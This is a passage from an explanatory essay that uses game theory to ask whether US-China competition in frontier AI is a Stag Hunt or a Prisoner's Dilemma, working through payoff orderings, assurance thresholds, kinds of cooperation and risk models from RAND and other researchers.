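# Is US-China AI Development a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma?

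## The two games and the question that separates them

The United States and China lead the world in developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and developers in each country share little with those in the other about how they build their most capable systems. People trying to explain this rivalry, or to find a way out of it, often use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. Some call the rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country is better off racing no matter what the other does. Others call it a Stag Hunt, in which each would hold back if it were sure that the other would.

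Which game the two countries are playing affects what an agreement to slow down would need. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a government would still race even if it fully trusted its rival to hold back, so the agreement would need penalties or rewards big enough to make restraint the better choice. In a Stag Hunt, such penalties may help but are not strictly necessary, because each government already prefers joint restraint to any other outcome. The hard part is giving each government good enough grounds to believe that the other will hold back.

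A game consists of players, the moves open to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Here the players are the United States and China, each treated as a single decision-maker. Each can cooperate, which means restraining the development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), or defect, which means racing to build it. These labels are broad, so the two countries may face one game over one kind of restraint and a different game over another. A payoff is a number for how much a player likes an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, from military security to the risk of a catastrophe.

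Two moves on each side make four outcomes. Game theorists give one player's payoffs the letters R, T, P and S, which stand for reward, temptation, punishment and the sucker's payoff:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R | S |
| **You defect** | T | P |

Which game two countries are in depends on how each of them ranks these four letters.

### The prisoners

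The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with two robbers held in separate cells, and a prosecutor who makes each the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor firearms charge. Silence is cooperation with the other robber, and confession is defection.

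If the partner stays silent, confessing brings freedom instead of a token sentence, and if the partner confesses, it brings early parole instead of a long sentence. Confessing is better either way, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The partner faces the same choice and reasons the same way, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. The payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma are therefore ordered T > R > P > S.

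Mutual confession is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either robber could walk free by confessing. The argument for confessing requires each player to know only its own payoffs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Nothing a robber could learn about the partner would change the choice. This matters a good deal for diplomacy, because even if the robbers could promise each other silence, each would still do better by confessing.

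The prisoner's dilemma was devised a few months before the story that gave it its name. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, where academics studied military strategy, created the game in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. They wanted to know whether players would settle on the equilibrium, and these two did not. Nash, who commented on a draft of the report, replied that how people play a hundred linked rounds does not show what is rational in a single one. Albert Tucker, another mathematician, then made up the prison story to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The economist Eric Rasmusen (2005), who wrote to Tucker to sort out conflicting citations, dates Tucker's unpublished handout to May 1950 and gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". The name "prisoner's dilemma" seems to have first appeared in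 print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

### The hunters

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the other story two centuries earlier, in his *Discourse on Inequality* of 1755. A party of early hunters lies in wait for a deer, and each has to stay at his post. A hare runs past one of them. Rousseau had no doubt that this hunter would have chased the hare and "would have cared very little about having caused his companions to lose theirs", as quoted in the Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag*.

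Rousseau did not assign values to a hare or a share of the deer. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) supplied them for a party of two. A hunter who chases a hare gets 3, whatever the other hunter does. If both wait for the deer, each gets a share worth 4. A hunter who waits for the deer alone gets 0.

With these payoffs, neither move is dominant. A hunter who expects the other to stay should stay too (4 against 3), and a hunter who expects the other to run off should chase a hare (3 against 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt the deer and one in which both hunt hares. Both hunters prefer the deer, but the payoffs don't guarantee they will get it. Skyrms says rational players can reach that outcome, but they need "a measure of trust". He finds the same game in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If both row, they get where they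 are going, but a man who rows alone wastes his effort.

A Stag Hunt has R above T, T at least as high as P, and P above S. In the hunting example, T and P are equal because a hare hunter catches the same amount whether or not the other hunter also goes for hare. T is higher than P if a lone hare hunter benefits from the lack of competition, as a country racing alone presumably would. Other writers call the game a trust dilemma or an assurance game. The name "assurance game" goes back to a 1967 article by the economist Amartya Sen.

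In both games, each player prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection (R above P), so a leader who says that everyone would be safer if nobody raced could be describing either one. In both, a player who is sure the other will defect should defect too (P above S). The games differ only in what a country would do if it were certain its rival would hold back. If it would hold back too, the game is a Stag Hunt (R above T). If it would take the chance to pull ahead, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma (T above R).

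The political scientist Andrew Kydd uses this same comparison to define trust as the belief that "the other side prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own ..." (quoted in Wheeler 2008). Mutual cooperation requires both countries to have that preference. Suppose one government would match its rival's restraint, but the rival would race in any case. If the first government knows this, it will race too, because holding back alone is its worst outcome, and the result is mutual defection.

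### From hunters to states

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied both stories to states, which have no world government to enforce their promises. States in a Stag Hunt rank the outcomes much as the hunters do. They most prefer general disarmament, then keeping a high level of arms while others disarm, then an arms race with a high risk of war, and finally being disarmed while their rivals are armed. These states arm only out of fear. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Jervis writes, states have "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect", so they arm both to protect themselves and to exploit a rival that has not armed.

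A shared first choice does not make states safe. A hunter may worry that another hunter has misunderstood the plan, can't resist a hare, or doubts a third. Saying so makes things worse, because the others then expect him to leave and have more reason to leave themselves. States also face problems that hunters don't. No government can bind its successors, so a rival that is content today may not be in ten years. And many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, whatever its intentions. This is the security dilemma of Jervis's title.

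A British army memorandum from 1903, which Jervis quotes in a footnote, shows how easily an official can lose sight of the question. Britain and Russia were each considering a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum's author weighed three possibilities. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at some expense. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. He recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build. Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. In the letters used above, the memorandum covers T, S and P but leaves out R. Without R, nobody can tell a Prisoner's Dilemma from a Stag Hunt, and anyone who compares only the other three outcomes will conclude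 that Britain must build.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that scholars would learn more from better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. This criticism is partly right, because governments negotiate, watch each other and change their minds, whereas players in the two games choose once, knowing little about what the other will do. But a richer model still needs payoffs, because any enforcement scheme has to be designed for one of two problems. A government that ranks T above R will want to cheat on an agreement even if it expects the other side to comply, while one that ranks R above T will want to cheat only if it expects the other side to cheat.

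### How sure is sure enough

A government in a Stag Hunt never has certainty about its rival, so it needs to know how much confidence will do. Let p be the probability, in that government's own judgement, that the rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is the better move when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the gain from matching a rival's restraint, weighted by the chance that the rival shows any. The right side is the loss from holding back alone, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the assurance threshold, the lowest probability of cooperation by the other side at which cooperating is the better move:

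threshold = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

Take a country with R = 10, T = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. It would lose 5 by holding back alone and gain 2 by matching restraint, so its threshold is 5/7, or about 71%. This country ranks mutual restraint above everything else, but it should still race if it thinks there is a two-in-three chance that its rival will hold back.

If S rises from 0 to 4 and the other payoffs stay the same, perhaps because the country has found that it could catch up quickly if its rival broke an agreement, holding back alone loses the country only 1 point and the threshold falls to 1/3. The rival is no more trustworthy than before, but the country needs much less trust to hold back. This fits Jervis's view that the fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. He observes that a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely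 to go for the hare, even if he likes venison and thinks well of his companions. A state that can survive a broken promise can wait to see what its rival does. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was partly about the size of S. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviets got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

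Finally, suppose T rises from 8 to 12. A country that is completely sure of its rival's restraint now gets 10 for holding back and 12 for racing, so it races. In the inequality above, R − T is now negative while P − S is still positive, so no value of p between 0 and 1 satisfies it. No degree of trust is enough to make a country hold back, whether S is 0 or 4, so changing T alone has turned the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

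The game's name changes at T = 10, but behaviour does not change abruptly there. With S back at 0, the threshold is 83% when T is 9 and 98% when T is 9.9. At 9.9 a country is still in a Stag Hunt, but it would need so much assurance that its behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of a country in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The names depend only on the order of the payoffs, while the threshold depends on the size of the gaps between them, so one Stag Hunt can differ more in practice from another than from a Prisoner's Dilemma with similar payoffs.

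A government that has no idea what its rival will choose can treat the two moves as equally likely. The equilibrium it would choose on that assumption is the risk-dominant one. Mutual racing is risk-dominant if T + P is larger than R + S, which is equivalent to the threshold being above 50%. In the example with S = 0, racing is worth 6.5 on average and restraint only 5, so mutual racing is risk-dominant. With S = 4, restraint is worth 7, so mutual restraint is risk-dominant instead. The threshold in the hunters' game is 75%, so a hunter who has no idea what the other will do should chase the hare.

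A more cautious rule, called maximin, is to choose the move whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of restraint is S and the worst outcome of racing is P. Since P exceeds S in every Stag Hunt, a government that follows this rule will always race, however much it trusts its rival. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule is better suited to contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A rational opponent in such a contest tries to bring about the first player's worst outcome, whereas a rational opponent in a Stag Hunt may be happy to see the first player do well.

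So a Stag Hunt can end in mutual defection and stay there. Once both sides are racing, a country that stops by itself drops from P to S. For both to stop, each has to change its mind about what the other will do, and Skyrms remarks that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't explain how or why that would happen. In his models of large populations, if players mostly adopt whatever has had the highest payoffs and only occasionally make a random mistake, the population spends almost all of its time hunting hares. In experiments, however, some people hunt the stag even when it is risky, and two governments are not a large population of strangers. Both games can produce a race, so the fact that two countries are racing is poor evidence about which game they are in.

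Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Skyrms takes a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, and supposes that after every round there is a 60% chance of another. He allows each player two plans: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Over the expected run of rounds, two players who follow the second plan get 7.5 each, and two constant defectors get 5 each. When the plans meet, the constant defector gets 7 and the other player gets 4. Those totals have the order of a Stag Hunt, in which the cooperative plan is better only if the other player is more than about 67% likely to choose it too. In Skyrms's view, the prospect of future rounds therefore replaces the prisoners' problem with the hunters' problem without solving the problem of cooperation. With these payoffs, defection becomes dominant again if the chance of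 another round falls below one half, and a race that one country could win outright might well last only a few rounds.

### Three other games

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt belong to a longer list of games ordered in this way. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, treats a 1966 taxonomy by Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer as the definitive list. Three other games come up in arguments about AI.

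In Chicken (T above R, R above S, S above P), each player wants to race if the other holds back, but to hold back if the other races, because both racing is the worst outcome. In Deadlock (T above P, P above R, R above S), each player prefers to race whatever the other does and also prefers both racing to both holding back, so they have nothing to negotiate. In Harmony (R above T, T above S, S above P, or the same with T and S swapped), each player does best by holding back whatever the other does.

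| Game | Payoff order | Best move if the other cooperates | Best move if the other defects | Where neither player gains by switching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Stag Hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects |
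| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P, or R > S > T > P | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

Writers on AI policy do confuse these games. *A Theory of International AI Coordination (2018)*, an essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, was an early attempt to work out which game the United States and China are playing, and it describes cooperation as the dominant strategy in a Stag Hunt. But under the essay's own ranking of outcomes, a player that expects defection does better to defect, so neither move is dominant. The essay's numerical example is actually a Harmony game. One player does better to cooperate whether the other cooperates (0.19 against −4.81) or defects (−4.91 against −10.1), and the other player's payoffs lead to the same conclusion. Two countries in that position would need no assurance from each other, whereas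 in the Stag Hunt with a threshold of 71%, both would race if each put the chance of the other's restraint at 50%.

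## What counts as cooperation in frontier AI research

Payoffs depend on the moves being considered, so people who disagree about which game the two countries are playing may have different moves in mind. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, say that AI competition looks more like a Stag Hunt than a race. They count policy, governance and trade together as cooperation, and they also defend American chip sales to China. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), say that the two countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they mean the choice to slow down, so the two articles could both be right. Zhang and Du think the two governments could still work together to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents without trusting each other, sharing frontier models or slowing down.

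At least eight activities go by the name of cooperation:

| Activity | What the other country gains | What the first country risks |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining the speed or scale of development | A rival that has stopped pulling ahead | Falling behind |
| Exchanging safety findings and incident reports | Warning of failures it has not yet had | Embarrassment, and showing attackers where the weaknesses are |
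| Joint testing and common standards | Results it can compare with its own | Giving outsiders access to its models and methods |
| Publishing methods | A quicker way to build its own systems | Part of its lead |
| Releasing open weights (a model's trained parameters, free to download) | A working model to run and adapt | Lost sales, and misuse it can't stop |
| Co-authoring papers | Ideas and expertise | Ideas and expertise leaving by the same route |
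| Selling chips | Compute, the hardware and electricity that AI runs on | A stronger rival |
| Building systems jointly | A share in the result | Leaks and sabotage |

Restraint slows frontier AI development, while selling chips, publishing methods and building systems jointly usually speed up at least one country's progress. If the two governments swapped their best training methods, they would be cooperating in the everyday sense, but anyone worried about the speed of development would count it as racing.

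Two countries can also cooperate on some of these activities and not others. Yaqi Li argues in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that cooperation between the two governments on AI policy collapsed in 2025 while cooperation between their researchers grew. One of his examples is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same AI terms side by side. At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the two countries lead a ban on training AI above a set threshold. Each country has very little to lose if the other ignores the glossary, but much more to lose if the other ignores the ban.

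Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, offered an early definition of cooperation between AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their usage, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in making its systems safe, secure and socially beneficial, and defects if its investment falls below that level. Two companies could therefore both cooperate while competing over everything else and racing as fast as safe practice allowed. The five factors they say favour cooperation are the five quantities in the assurance threshold: more trust (a higher p), a higher R, a higher S, a lower T and a lower P. They concede that cooperation comes in degrees in practice, that a company may defect without meaning to, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has.

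### A test for cooperation

A narrower definition makes the games easier to tell apart. An act counts as cooperation if it carries a disadvantage or risk for the side that takes it, if it benefits the other side, and if its value to the first side depends on how the other responds. In the notation above, P is greater than S because a side that acts alone ends up worse off than if neither had acted, and R is greater than S because it does better if the other side acts too. The definition doesn't settle whether T is greater than R or whether R is greater than P, so the game could still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Deadlock. It excludes Harmony, in which helping is the better choice whatever the other side does, and backing down in Chicken, which a country does to avoid a worse outcome for itself.

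The political scientist Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), similarly distinguished cooperation from harmony. States are in harmony when the policies each chooses for its own reasons happen to suit the others. They cooperate when they adjust their behaviour to what the others want or are likely to want.

Releasing a model's weights openly can help a rival country without being cooperation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases models that anyone can run, including its American competitors. If a company does this to win users, and would do it even if it knew that no American company would ever release anything in return, it is not cooperating, because it expects to benefit either way. A release that made sense only if others followed would count as cooperation. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart, though a company that keeps releasing models after its rivals have stopped is probably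 not waiting for them to reciprocate.

A chip sale is harder to classify because the seller and its government are in different positions. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, subject to a 25% fee on the sales. For Nvidia this is ordinary trade, worth making if the price is high enough. The American government takes on a risk that outlasts the payment, since the chips could help China catch up. It was cooperating if it accepted that risk in the hope of a later concession from China, but not if it just wanted the fee and the market share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the permission as a sign that the US government has not consistently raced. That seems fair, but a government can race inconsistently without restraining its own developers, and the sale gives Chinese developers more compute to race with.

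Unauthorized copying is not cooperation. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. If a Chinese company distills an American model against the owner's wishes, know-how passes to China and the American company is harmed, but the American company hasn't chosen to cooperate or defect. Measuring cooperation by the amount of know-how that passes between the two countries will therefore overstate it.

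Finally, an American and a Chinese firm might independently adopt the same safety test. Something like this may be happening, since *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations are converging with American and British ones. If the laboratory chose those methods because they were the best available, this is harmony in Keohane's sense. If it took on a slow and expensive test because it expected American developers to keep running theirs, this is cooperation. Both cases would meet Askell and colleagues' definition of cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) would probably count only the second. It divides cooperation into collaboration, in which the parties work jointly, and coordination, in which they acknowledge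 shared views or agree to pursue a common goal separately, and two firms that have never communicated are doing neither.

The test excludes some very useful acts. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall and colleagues call this cooperation, but it fails the test because a lower risk of an accidental Soviet launch made Americans safer whatever Moscow did in return. Such an act may well be better than one that passes the test, because it needs no trust. The test only identifies acts for which it matters whether the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt.

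### Three choices, three games

Take two similar countries that each decide whether to do one of these things, and score the outcome in which neither does it as 0. Let c be what it costs a country to do it, g what a country gains when the other one does it, and j an extra effect, good or bad, that appears only if both do it. Then R = g − c + j, T = g, P = 0 and S = −c. With some invented numbers, three choices give three different games:

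| Choice | c | g | j | Both do it (R) | Only the other does (T) | Neither does (P) | Only you do (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining development | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Sharing safety findings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Stag Hunt |
| Sharing capability code | 5 | 4 | −1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | −5 | Deadlock |

For restraint, j is the drop in shared danger (the harm to both countries if hurried development goes wrong) that comes only when both slow down. For safety findings, j is what the two countries' reports reveal together. For example, the combined reports might show that a failure that looked like one company's mistake affects every system of that type. For capability code (the software and methods that make systems more powerful), j is negative because both countries speed up and the shared danger grows.

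A country receives g whether or not it acts, so g should not affect its decision. If it acts, it loses c for certain and gains j only if the other side also acts, which has probability p. Acting is therefore worthwhile if pj is greater than c, so the assurance threshold for p is c/j. This threshold is 1/2 for safety findings, but for restraint it is 5/3, which no probability can reach. If mutual restraint removed more danger, so that j was 6 instead of 3, the threshold would be 5/6 and restraint would also be a Stag Hunt, though a demanding one. Much of the disagreement about which game the countries are playing is over whether j is larger than c for restraint.

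The size of g does affect whether a deal is worth having. Both countries gain from a mutual exchange only if g + j is greater than c, which holds for restraint (7 against 5) but not for code (3 against 5). So a government with these payoffs could, without contradicting itself, refuse to discuss code, insist on penalties for breaking an agreement on restraint, and ask only for reasonable assurance before exchanging safety findings.

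It would also help to keep the three choices separate. If negotiators combined them into a package that each country had to accept or reject whole, the payoffs would add up to R = 3, T = 10, P = 0 and S = −11, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The countries would then lose the exchange of safety findings along with the rest, even though that exchange alone needed only a 50% chance that the other side would reciprocate. This is a reason to be wary of calling everything from trade to governance one Stag Hunt, as Babic and Wong do.

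### How safety work leaks capability know-how

All this assumed that companies lose little by sharing safety findings, which may not be true. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that companies may find it hard to separate research ideas, results, datasets and code from their product plans and technical infrastructure. Their example of careful sharing was GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in stages while giving access to a few research partners. Later work explains in more detail how safety research can help a rival build stronger systems.

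Some techniques can make a model both better behaved and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that this technique can train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology as readily as values that Americans would support.

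Testing can also reveal ways to make models more capable. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the methods they use may work just as well outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction improved results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have it built into their standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous capability also lets a developer who wants that capability measure progress toward it.

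Even basic research carries some risk. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, mostly hoping to show that it is safe. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired designs that were more efficient but no safer. Efficiency is especially useful to developers who are short of chips, as many in China are.

A recent case suggests that the evidence behind a safety finding can be more sensitive than the finding itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside evaluation of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has commercial reasons to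 define such information broadly, so the redactions don't prove that all of it was dangerous to share. But a foreign government would have to take much of the report on trust, which the US and China lack.

How much leaks depends on the kind of safety work. Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas against four risks of working with a rival:

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival gain ground | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives the rival a chance to do harm |
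|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are the safest area for cooperation because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification, which lets one country check that another is keeping an agreement, is also relatively safe. A method for confirming how much compute a training run used, for instance, reveals little about how to train a better model. But inspectors could see more of a data centre than they should, or a rival helping to design the checks could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest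 developing the verification tools in the open and paying people to find such flaws. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also be used for other work.

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements. They help estimate c but not j, because they leave out the benefits. Agreeing on protocols may have a low c, but if it achieves little, the threshold c/j could still be high.

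Other researchers are more optimistic about evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists some risk evaluations, along with verification and risk-management standards, as "areas of mutual interest" in which competitors can work together without giving up much. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing information about aviation safety. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, so the view has support among people in both countries' companies. But it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which may well include the methods that draw out a model's best performance. Zhang and Du's article also describes a problem unrelated to leaks, which is that reporting a failure hurts whoever reports it and benefits everyone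 else.

RAND also worries that, even if nothing leaked, better safety techniques might let Chinese organisations develop and deploy AI faster. They might, for instance, become willing to put AI that is safer but still unreliable into military systems. American officials declined to share permissive action links with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness. RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. It recommends starting with risk-management protocols and incident reporting, where China has practical experience that the United States could learn from.

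In the example above, sharing safety findings brought a loss of 1 and a joint gain of 2. If leaks and other side effects raised the loss to 3, R would fall to 1 while T stayed at 2, and the Stag Hunt would become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Removing the sensitive details could reduce the loss, but removing too much of what made the findings useful would also shrink the joint gain.

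## The payoffs that decide which game it is

Restraint is a Stag Hunt when the shared danger it removes outweighs what a country gives up by holding back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use four quantities to define these two amounts in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND. In their model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development (cooperation) and a faster pace that takes resources away from managing risk (defection). The model assumes that one of them is certain to be the first to build AGI (AI that can do most human cognitive work).

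The country that is first gets A. The other gets B, which is smaller but still positive, because it can adopt the technology once it exists. If both move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the country that holds back is first with probability x, which is below one half. And if either country races, both pay c, the shared danger. (In the examples above, c was the cost of acting. From here on it is the danger.)

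| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | R = 0.5A + 0.5B | S = xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **You race** | T = (1 − x)A + xB − c | P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country that races alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Being first instead of second is worth A − B, the first-mover advantage. Before counting the danger, then, racing alone gains a country

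k = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

A country that races while the other holds back gains k but also brings on the danger c, which joint restraint would have avoided. Its payoff T is therefore R + k − c, where R is the payoff from joint restraint. If k is larger than c, T is above R and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma; if c is larger, it is a Stag Hunt. Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game, but its payoffs are ordered as in a Stag Hunt.

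The RAND report does not calculate an assurance threshold, but one follows from its table. Against a rival that races, racing improves a country's odds by the same amount as before and the danger is there either way, so P − S equals k. Against a rival that holds back, R − T equals c − k. Putting these into the formula for the threshold gives

threshold = k / [(c − k) + k] = k/c.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 40, and a country that holds back against a racer has a 30% chance of being first anyway. Then k is 0.2 × 60, or 12, and the game depends on the danger:

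| Shared danger (c) | R | T | P | S | Game | Assurance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 77 | 65 | 53 | Prisoner's Dilemma | None is high enough |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 50 | 38 | Stag Hunt | 60% |
| 30 | 70 | 52 | 40 | 28 | Stag Hunt | 40% |

Restraint becomes risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a government with no idea what its rival will do, when the danger c exceeds 24, which is twice k. Such a government should race at c = 20 and hold back at c = 30.

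Because the threshold is a ratio, halving k helps cooperation as much as doubling c. A government could reduce k without changing anyone's mind about the danger, either by narrowing the gap between first and second place or by making sure that a country that holds back can keep up. Even if racing guaranteed first place, it would only raise a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 100%, so k can never exceed half the first-mover advantage. In the example that limit is 30, so if the danger were larger than 30, the game would be a Stag Hunt however well racing worked.

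Only the danger that racing adds counts toward c. Any risk that remains at the baseline pace lowers all four payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. For example, a catastrophe might lower each country's payoff by 500 and have a probability of 30% at the baseline pace and 32% if anyone races. Then c is 2% of 500, or 10, which is less than 12, so the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the probability were 1% at the baseline pace and 7% in a race, c would be 30 and they would be in a Stag Hunt, even though AGI would be far safer overall. A government can therefore be terrified of AGI and still see a reason to race, if it thinks that going more slowly would hardly reduce the danger.

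The RAND report presents its model as a neutral way to compare views and puts no numbers on A, B, x or c. Despite its title, it therefore does not show that the United States and China are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Abraham and colleagues list many things the model leaves out, including private information, countries with different payoffs, and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Their repeated version also counts returns from ordinary AI progress along the way.

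### When one racer is enough

In RAND's table, c appears in both cells of the column where the other country races. A country whose rival races therefore bears the danger whether or not it races too, so the danger gives it no reason to hold back. P stays above S however large c becomes, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a theory on this cancellation. In Tan's model, the race has already begun and each country is deciding when to deploy. The country that comes second gets almost nothing, and if the first country's AGI goes wrong, it ruins both, so waiting doesn't protect either country from the other's mistake. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe would widen the range of conditions in which both countries deploy despite expecting to lose by it, and would not slow the race. In the model, smaller disasters along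 the way would not stop them either.

The RAND model and Tan's are compatible, because a large danger can make mutual restraint stable in a race that hasn't started and still fail to stop one that has. But both assume that one reckless country creates the whole danger. If a second racer made a catastrophe more likely, as Abraham and colleagues accept it might, holding back would do some good even against a rival that was racing. If e is the extra danger from the second racer, P falls by e and the threshold becomes (k − e)/(c − e). With k at 12 and c at 20, setting e to 4 lowers the threshold from 60% to 50%. If e is 15, it exceeds the gain from racing, so each country does better to hold back whatever the other does, and the game is Harmony. With e still at 15 but c at 5, the game is Chicken, which can't arise in RAND's table as long as the danger is a cost.

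Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Unlike RAND, they assume that the danger comes only from the winner's system. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Because a country that pauses might still win, its pause can prevent a disaster even if the other country races, which is impossible in RAND's model.

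Suppose two equally capable rivals are in a winner-takes-all contest, losing counts as zero, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. A country that races then beats one that pauses about 82% of the time. If a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the paper's payoff function makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times it is a Stag Hunt, and beyond that it is Harmony. The 15% is an assumption loosely based on surveys of researchers, so the exact thresholds don't mean much. The more important result is that the Stag Hunt has an upper limit, beyond which neither country needs to trust the other in order to pause.

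Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same pattern in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model in which two firms keep adjusting their speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of it. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is to race. When it is moderate, racing and pacing (staying close to what safety research can support) are both equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is. A firm with a lead sets the level of danger by itself, so if the danger is great enough, it will stop and wait even while its rival races to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players also cared about harm to society.

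Whether mutual racing can persist despite a very large danger therefore depends on how much safer one country could make the world by holding back alone. If holding back alone wouldn't make it any safer, fear of catastrophe can't end a race that is already under way, though it can keep two countries from starting one.

### Stopping instead of slowing

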